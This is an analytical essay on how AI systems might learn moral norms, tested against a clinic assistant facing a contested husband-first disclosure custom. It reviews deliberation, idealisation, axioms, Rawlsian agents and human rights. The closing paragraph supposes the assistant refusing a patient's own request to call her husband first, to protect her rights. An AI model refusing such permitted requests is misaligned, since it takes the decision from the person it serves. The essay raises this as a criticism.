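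OpenAI funded several experiments in public decision-making through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and Konya's method grew out of one of them. For *Collective Alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour. The respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. Respondents gave reasons for their answers but did not discuss the questions with one another, so this was a survey rather than a deliberation. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on.

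Google DeepMind's researchers have not moved from experiments to public decisions either. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances before it can fulfil its promise.

A company has good reasons to keep the final decision, because it is responsible for the harm its models cause and the public may ask for something dangerous or impossible. But part of the case for deliberation was that people can contest the resulting judgments. Respondents who give their views once and then learn from a blog post which ones the company accepted have little chance to do that.

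### What could a discussion add at the clinic?

The clinic already knows that 45% of residents approve of the husband-first custom. A discussion could reveal what they want from it. Suppose the women and men meet separately, then exchange anonymous written comments through a facilitator. Some men explain that they want to be there when their wives hear bad news. Some women reply that they would like this too, but want to decide for themselves. They might settle on asking each woman in private, and add that the nurse should also ask whom she wants with her. The men who only wanted to give comfort could accept this, but those who believe a husband has a right to the news could not. The clinic would at least know how many objections rested on that belief.

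Anonymity would be harder to achieve in a small town than in *STELA*, whose participants were strangers from across the country. Neighbours recognise one another's faces, voices and family stories. A woman may also have to explain to her husband why she went to the meeting.

If the women with the most to fear stay at home, the discussion will make the custom look more popular than it is. Suppose 100 of the 350 women who do not approve of it stay away and all the others attend. Support among the women present is then 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, compared with 30% among all the town's women. If the discussion also draws people towards the majority in the room, as the Habermas Machine's did, the views of those present will be an even poorer guide to those of the absent women. The clinic can check for this by comparing the views of the women at the meeting with the earlier ballot of the whole town,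 and it can send the proposal to every woman for a private vote before the assistant follows it.

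## Can principles or idealised judgments correct flawed moral data?

The clinic's ballots and meetings record what residents think, including any mistakes. A builder who distrusts such data can try to correct it by estimating what people would say if they knew the facts and judged without prejudice, or by giving the machine moral principles that override some of what people teach it.

### What would people say if they knew more?

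In 1976 the American Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall repeated a claim he had first made in 1972. He wrote that most Americans did not know the facts they needed to judge the death penalty, and that if they did, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He was relying on an idealised judgment that nobody had yet made, rather than on the opinions people held.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues turn Marshall's idea into a method for machines in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A program trained on hundreds of his earlier choices could predict what he would say if he were rested, informed and impartial. The surgeon would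 still decide, but if his choice differed from the prediction, he would have a reason to reconsider.

The method has five steps:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Tidy the list and ask new participants to check it.
3. Have people choose between patients when the facts on the list conflict. They may also flip a coin, which shows which differences they think too small to matter.
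4. Fit a model to each person's choices.
5. Estimate how those choices would change without ignorance, confusion or bias.

The last step, idealisation, needs a separate experiment for each kind of error. To measure ignorance, researchers can give participants different amounts of information and compare their answers. To look for confusion, they can describe patients by three, six or nine facts. Someone who gives a fact great weight only when nine are listed may be overwhelmed, although Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues admit that she may think the fact matters in combination with others. They had not tried all of these experiments when they proposed them.

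The clinic could estimate informed judgment in the same way. Suppose it gives a random sample of residents a leaflet saying that husbands who hear first sometimes pass the news on late. Among those residents, 44% of men approve of the husband-first custom instead of 60%, and 26% of women instead of 30%. With equal numbers of men and women, the town's estimated informed approval is 35%, down from 45%. But a leaflet about women who had to take bad news alone might have raised approval, and both leaflets could be true. A fully informed resident would know everything in both. Since no experiment can supply every relevant fact, whoever writes the leaflet can influence the estimate.

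Information does not always lead people to agree, either. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* treats Marshall's claim as confirmed, citing a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar, but one study is thin support for a general method. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both groups reported becoming more convinced of their original view.

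### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues want to correct people's moral judgments by the standards those people set for themselves. In their early surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. If a participant who agreed nevertheless makes choices that favour men, correcting those choices applies her own standard. The surveys found no such agreement about criminal records, mental health or dependants, so the method does not justify calling the influence of these factors a bias.

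This defence has merit, but it fails where a norm is contested. Neuman points out in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that every charge of bias presupposes a view of how people ought to be treated. Supporters of the husband-first custom think that a patient's sex *should* affect who hears her result. If the clinic asked the whole town, it would find no consensus that sex is irrelevant, and it could not call the custom a bias without taking a side.

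Hiding the patient's sex would not help. Residents would read about "a married patient" and "the patient's spouse", and most would probably say that the patient should hear first. But nobody can state the husband-first custom without mentioning sex, so the clinic would have removed the disputed question instead of learning what unbiased residents think about it. Concealment works better for kidney allocation, where a person can compare two patients without knowing their race. Even then, other details can reveal what was hidden, as a postcode often reveals race or wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues would therefore compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correct the model for any gap. This check requires the information that was hidden from participants.

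Idealisation is easier to defend when it corrects plain mistakes of fact. If some men support the custom because they wrongly believe the law requires it, they and their opponents can agree that the belief should not count. The corrected judgment is still a prediction about people, and Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues claim only that it is evidence of what is right.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

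Self-interest is harder to correct than ignorance, because someone who benefits from a custom may already know all the facts about it. Rawls's answer was the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own class, sex, race, talents or religion. Because they do not know which groups they belong to, they have no reason to favour a particular one.

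Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a version of the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their own position when they chose a principle to govern an AI system were more likely than those who did to choose one that put the worst-off first. They also more often endorsed such principles on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness. Political orientation and attitudes to risk did not explain it.

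The finding about risk matters because the veil alone does not favour the worst-off. As Neuman recounts, the economist John Harsanyi showed in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anybody, who maximises her expected benefit, will choose whatever gives the highest average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents of the clinic's town agreed on what each rule costs and brings:

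| Rule | Each husband | Each wife | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband hears first | +3 | −2 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Patient hears first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harsanyi's chooser keeps the custom, since +0.5 is greater than 0. Rawls's chooser looks at the worst position and rejects the custom. Weidinger and colleagues found little sign that people behind a veil protect the worst-off only because they fear ending up there. This makes the choices more useful as moral data, though it does not prove Harsanyi wrong.

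The residents would also have to agree on the numbers, and a supporter of the custom may deny that a wife loses anything by hearing the news after her husband. The veil in Rawls's thought experiment hides such convictions too, but no experimenter can make a participant forget what she believes about marriage. Critics add that forgetting would remove relevant knowledge, such as what a woman learned about the custom by sitting in a corridor while a doctor spoke to her husband.

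Neuman speculates that language models might avoid this dilemma. A model has no sex, class or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people with many kinds of lives, so it might offer "a view from everywhere". He also lists less flattering explanations for impartial-sounding answers: the model may be averaging its training text, repeating the views of dominant institutions, or using phrases that its later training rewarded. To tell these apart, he suggests inventing groups called Orins, Belans and Taves and checking whether a model protects whichever is worst off, even when the labels change. In the clinic's town, men wrote 85% of the texts that the "view from everywhere" would come from.

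### How testimony about a norm adds up

Rather than adjust people's judgments one by one, a builder can give the machine a few moral principles that no amount of testimony can change. Olson, whose argument about moral luck appeared earlier, has built such a system with fellow computer scientist Kenneth Forbus.

The program in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) starts by learning norms from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It stores each one in four parts: the behaviour, the context, how people evaluate the behaviour, and how common it is. Because the last two are separate, the program can record that cheating is common without concluding that it is acceptable.

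In the evaluation, the program must choose among *obligatory*, *optional* and *impermissible*. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can leave some of it undecided. Each piece of testimony spreads a total "mass" of 1 over the answers, or sets of answers, that it supports. For example, a child who sees another diner throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting has evidence that this is either obligatory or optional, but cannot yet tell which.

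If two pieces of testimony have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, the combined mass for an answer or set of answers *C* is

*m*(*C*) = Σ *m*₁(*A*) × *m*₂(*B*) / (1 − *K*)

The sum covers every pair *A* and *B* whose overlap is exactly *C*, and *K* is the total for the pairs that contradict each other.

Suppose a neighbour tells the clinic's assistant that informing the husband first is obligatory, with mass 0.6, and a nurse says that it is impermissible, with mass 0.5. The rest of each stays undecided. The contradiction is *K* = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so

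- obligatory: 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.43
- impermissible: 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.29
- undecided: 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.29

The program's belief in "obligatory" is 0.43. The answer's plausibility, meaning everything that does not count against it, is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. By default, the program accepts a norm only if the average of the two reaches 0.9, and here it is 0.57.

This caution disappears as testimony accumulates. If each resident's statement carries a mass of 0.6, the outcome depends on how many more residents take one side than the other, and hardly at all on that side's share. With 303 people calling the custom obligatory and 300 calling it impermissible, the average is 0.94 and the program accepts it. The rule turns an almost even split into near certainty because it treats every statement as independent evidence, as the earlier Bayesian calculation did. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson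 (2025) has since modified the combination rule and also considers how ambiguous and how reliable testimony is. He now separates finding out which norms a population believes in from deciding which to adopt.

### What an axiom overrides

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a program with five moral axioms. Four are prohibitions: harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and unfairness. The fifth is an obligation to help.

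The program's general knowledge includes, for example, the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so the program can prove that anyone who kicks a dog harms an agent. Since harming an agent is impermissible, and whatever falls under a prohibited act is also prohibited, kicking a dog is impermissible. In Olson's terms, this conclusion is knowledge, and anything the program learns from testimony is belief. When the two conflict, the program follows the knowledge, however many people tell it that kicking dogs is good. If no axiom applies, it follows the belief.

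To see whether this works, Olson and Forbus ran a version of the test for luck described earlier. They took descriptions of bad behaviour from psychologists' studies and trained the program in an "Inverted World", where eating with one's fingers, talking back to teachers and hitting people are obligatory.

| Type of rule | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
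| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

For conventions, "correct" means adopting the reversed rule. The one miss was talking back to a teacher, which the program connected with harm.

The failure on obligations follows from the logic. A ban on harm covers every kind of harm, so the program can apply the general rule to a particular act. But a duty to help is not a duty to help in every possible way, so the program cannot infer from it a duty to share. When its teachers told it that helping an injured person is wrong, the program adopted that judgment. This gap is serious because neglect can hurt people as badly as violence.

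The perfect score on prohibitions also needs careful interpretation, because where the psychologists' studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional, the researchers relabelled it to fit their axioms. They also added concepts by hand when the program lacked them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that axioms can protect a machine from teachers who reverse the verdicts, but it is no evidence about rules whose moral status people dispute, because the researchers had already settled that status in the answer key.

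### Which premise does the work at the clinic?

Olson and Forbus think that some acts are wrong "full stop" and that societies can be mistaken about them. Suppose the clinic agrees and gives its assistant their axiom about freedom. The argument would be:

1. Hindering a person's freedom is impermissible.
2. Telling a woman's husband her result first, without her agreement, hinders her freedom.
3. So telling him first without her agreement is impermissible.

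Nearly everyone in town could accept the first premise, including men who would never give up the custom. Those men would reject the second because, in their view, a wife's medical news belongs to the family, so she has lost no freedom that was hers. The disagreement is therefore about the second premise, which restates the contested norm as a definition.

A different axiom, the ban on harm, could even favour the custom. If hearing bad news by herself harms a woman, the ban forbids telling her first. The program would store both "kicking is a kind of harming" and "telling her husband is a kind of hindering" as general knowledge, and an engineer may have typed in either. Critics of the assistant's verdict would have to challenge these entries, since the axioms would seem beyond dispute.

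Leaving out the second premise would not be neutral, because the assistant would then find no axiom that applied, classify the custom as a convention, and learn it from whoever taught it.

### Testing the reasons for an action

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, want principles that do not depend on a list of forbidden acts. They turn the anchored alignment described earlier into three tests of an "action plan", which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. The agent must be able to believe rationally that

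- everyone with the same reasons could act the same way without defeating those reasons (generalisation),
- no other available plan that passes the remaining tests would produce more total benefit (utility), and
- the plan is compatible with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent (autonomy).

The first test can be worked through with an ambulance. The driver's reason, *C*, is that she will arrive sooner with siren and lights. Her action, *A*, is to use them. For driver *a*, the plan passes only if this statement is true:

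◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

In words, *a* can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (*P*) for every driver with this reason to use the siren, while the siren still gets *a* there sooner and she uses it. If every ambulance used its siren on every trip, including drives to lunch, and other motorists stopped making way as a result, the siren would no longer save time, *C*(*a*) would be false, and the plan would fail the test. A narrower plan, to use the siren when it saves time *and* a patient is in danger, could pass.

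Builders can check whether the statement is true by surveying motorists on whether they would ignore overused sirens. The test itself comes from moral philosophy, and Kim and colleagues say their article does not try to defend the principles in full.

The autonomy test looks more promising for the clinic and is less crude than a ban on interference. Grabbing a pedestrian who has not noticed a car is compatible with the pedestrian's plan, which was to cross if no cars were coming. But if a wife plans to decide for herself who hears her result, the assistant's plan to call her husband first is incompatible with hers and fails the test unless she gives informed consent.

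But her husband may plan to hear first, and her plan is incompatible with his. Kim and colleagues allow interference with an unethical plan, and they count a plan as unethical if it interferes with an ethical one. Each spouse's plan is therefore unethical if the other's is ethical. Unless one of the plans fails another test, the definition is circular. Resolving this requires the premise that a woman should control news about her own body, which the axiom also needed.

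### Learning principles from experts' cases

The philosopher Susan Anderson and her husband Michael, a computer scientist, use a learning program to derive a general principle from ethicists' examples of appropriate behaviour, rather than writing the principle themselves. According to the magazine Discover, in 2010 they deployed the first ethically programmed robot, a toddler-sized machine that reminds elderly people at home to take their medicine. It has to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse. The Andersons later built an interface that takes ethicists through a series of questions.

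Suppose ethicists agree that the robot should accept a patient's refusal of a mild painkiller but call a nurse if the patient refuses a heart drug. The program could infer that only serious likely harm outweighs autonomy, and then apply that principle to a medicine the ethicists never discussed. Unlike Delphi, such a robot can give a reason that a patient or doctor can examine.

The approach needs cases on which the experts agree, but experts rarely agree when a norm is contested. Even if ethicists did agree about the clinic, their agreement might reflect their shared education, and the earlier objection that their intuitions are little better than other people's would still apply.

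### Agents that look after the worst-off

A principle can also shape which norms arise. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes simulated agents that follow maximin, Rawls's principle of making the worst position as good as possible. Four agents share a small grid where berries grow. They lose health at every step and regain it by eating, and they can throw berries to one another. In one version each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

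All the agents learned by trial and error and earned points for throwing berries. The Rawlsian agents earned an extra 0.4 points for an action that improved the worst-off agent's situation, and lost 0.4 points if they could have taken such an action but didn't. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave them fewer points for finding and eating berries. The researchers counted a behaviour as a norm when 90% of the agents shared it. The Rawlsian groups developed more norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry when the agent is healthy and a neighbour is doing badly.

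| Average over 2,000 runs with allotments | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Berries eaten by the agent who ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of a run, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Agents rewarded for helping the worst-off did help them, as expected. Total well-being also rose, which is more interesting because protecting the worst-off could have lowered it. The difference in berries was small enough to be due to chance, and the gain in survival was tiny.

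Woodgate and colleagues present the principle as a way to stop agents from copying norms that exploit some agents. It works on the grid because well-being is a number, calculated from health and berries, that every agent can see. In the clinic's town, a builder would first have to decide whether a husband's embarrassment and a wife's loss of privacy belong on the same scale.

### Human rights as a common floor

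Some theorists look for principles that people have already accepted, at least formally. The obvious candidate is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Delphi's developers used it to test their model for prejudice. Gabriel considers human rights a possible basis for aligning AI because people from different religious and philosophical traditions can support them.

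Used as a minimum standard, rights rule out some conduct and leave the rest to local custom, much as hypernorms do in Donaldson and Dunfee's theory. A machine could learn a town's greetings and table manners from its residents and still refuse to help with forced labour. Rights are also more specific than an axiom about freedom. Article 12 of the Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and Article 16 gives men and women equal rights during marriage. If spouses have equal rights, the town's view that a man should be the first to hear his own result also applies to a woman and hers.

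This supplies the premise the axiom lacked, but it comes from a document the town's residents did not write. Supporters of the custom could also answer that spouses can have equal rights and different roles. Courts and committees settle such questions for governments, but an assistant would apply an interpretation its builder chose.

### Whose principles are they?

Experts can apply even a good principle paternalistically. Suppose the builder of the clinic's assistant reads Article 16 and forbids the assistant ever to tell a husband first. This would override the 150 women who approve of the custom and any other woman who wants her husband to soften the news. The rule "tell nobody before the patient unless she asks" is consistent with the same article and leaves the choice to her. Much of the paternalism comes from how a builder words a principle, and the people the principle affects can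 help word it.

Goffi (2021), in *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, argues more broadly that "universal" AI ethics is mostly Western. He estimates that 70% of the ethical codes researchers had identified came from the West, which has little more than 15% of the world's people. China and India were almost absent, and Africa appeared only through international organisations. The codes also tend to rely on three European traditions, which judge an act by its consequences, by duty, or by the character it expresses. Goffi calls much of this "cosm-ethics", meaning ethical language that companies and governments use cosmetically to promote their interests.

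These counts are good evidence of who took part, but they don't show that the principles are wrong, since a principle can be sound wherever it was first written. The counts are also by country, and a code from Beijing or Riyadh could leave out Chinese or Saudi dissenters as thoroughly as one from Brussels does.

The debate over the Declaration illustrates both points. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected that the article on marriage reflected Western standards, and his country abstained from the final vote. Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, supported the same article because she thought it would help combat child and forced marriage. Hansa Mehta of India had the opening words changed from "all men" to "all human beings". These women fought for equality in marriage, which counts against the claim that it is a foreign idea.

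Dissenters have often used universal principles to criticise their own society's norms. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, held white Americans to the principles of their own Declaration of Independence. A builder who adopts a principle that dissenters already use is siding with some members of a culture against others. That choice still needs a defence, but it is different from imposing an outsider's morality on everyone. This argument has limits, because other dissenters argue from within their tradition, for example by reinterpreting scripture, and may resent a machine that speaks of rights. Defenders of a custom can also appeal to universal principles, such as religious freedom.

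People who invoke a principle may not want a machine to enforce it for them. A woman in the clinic's town may be certain she has a right to hear her own result first, and still ask the assistant to call her husband because she is not ready for the quarrel. If the assistant refused in order to protect that right, it would take away the decision the right was supposed to give her.
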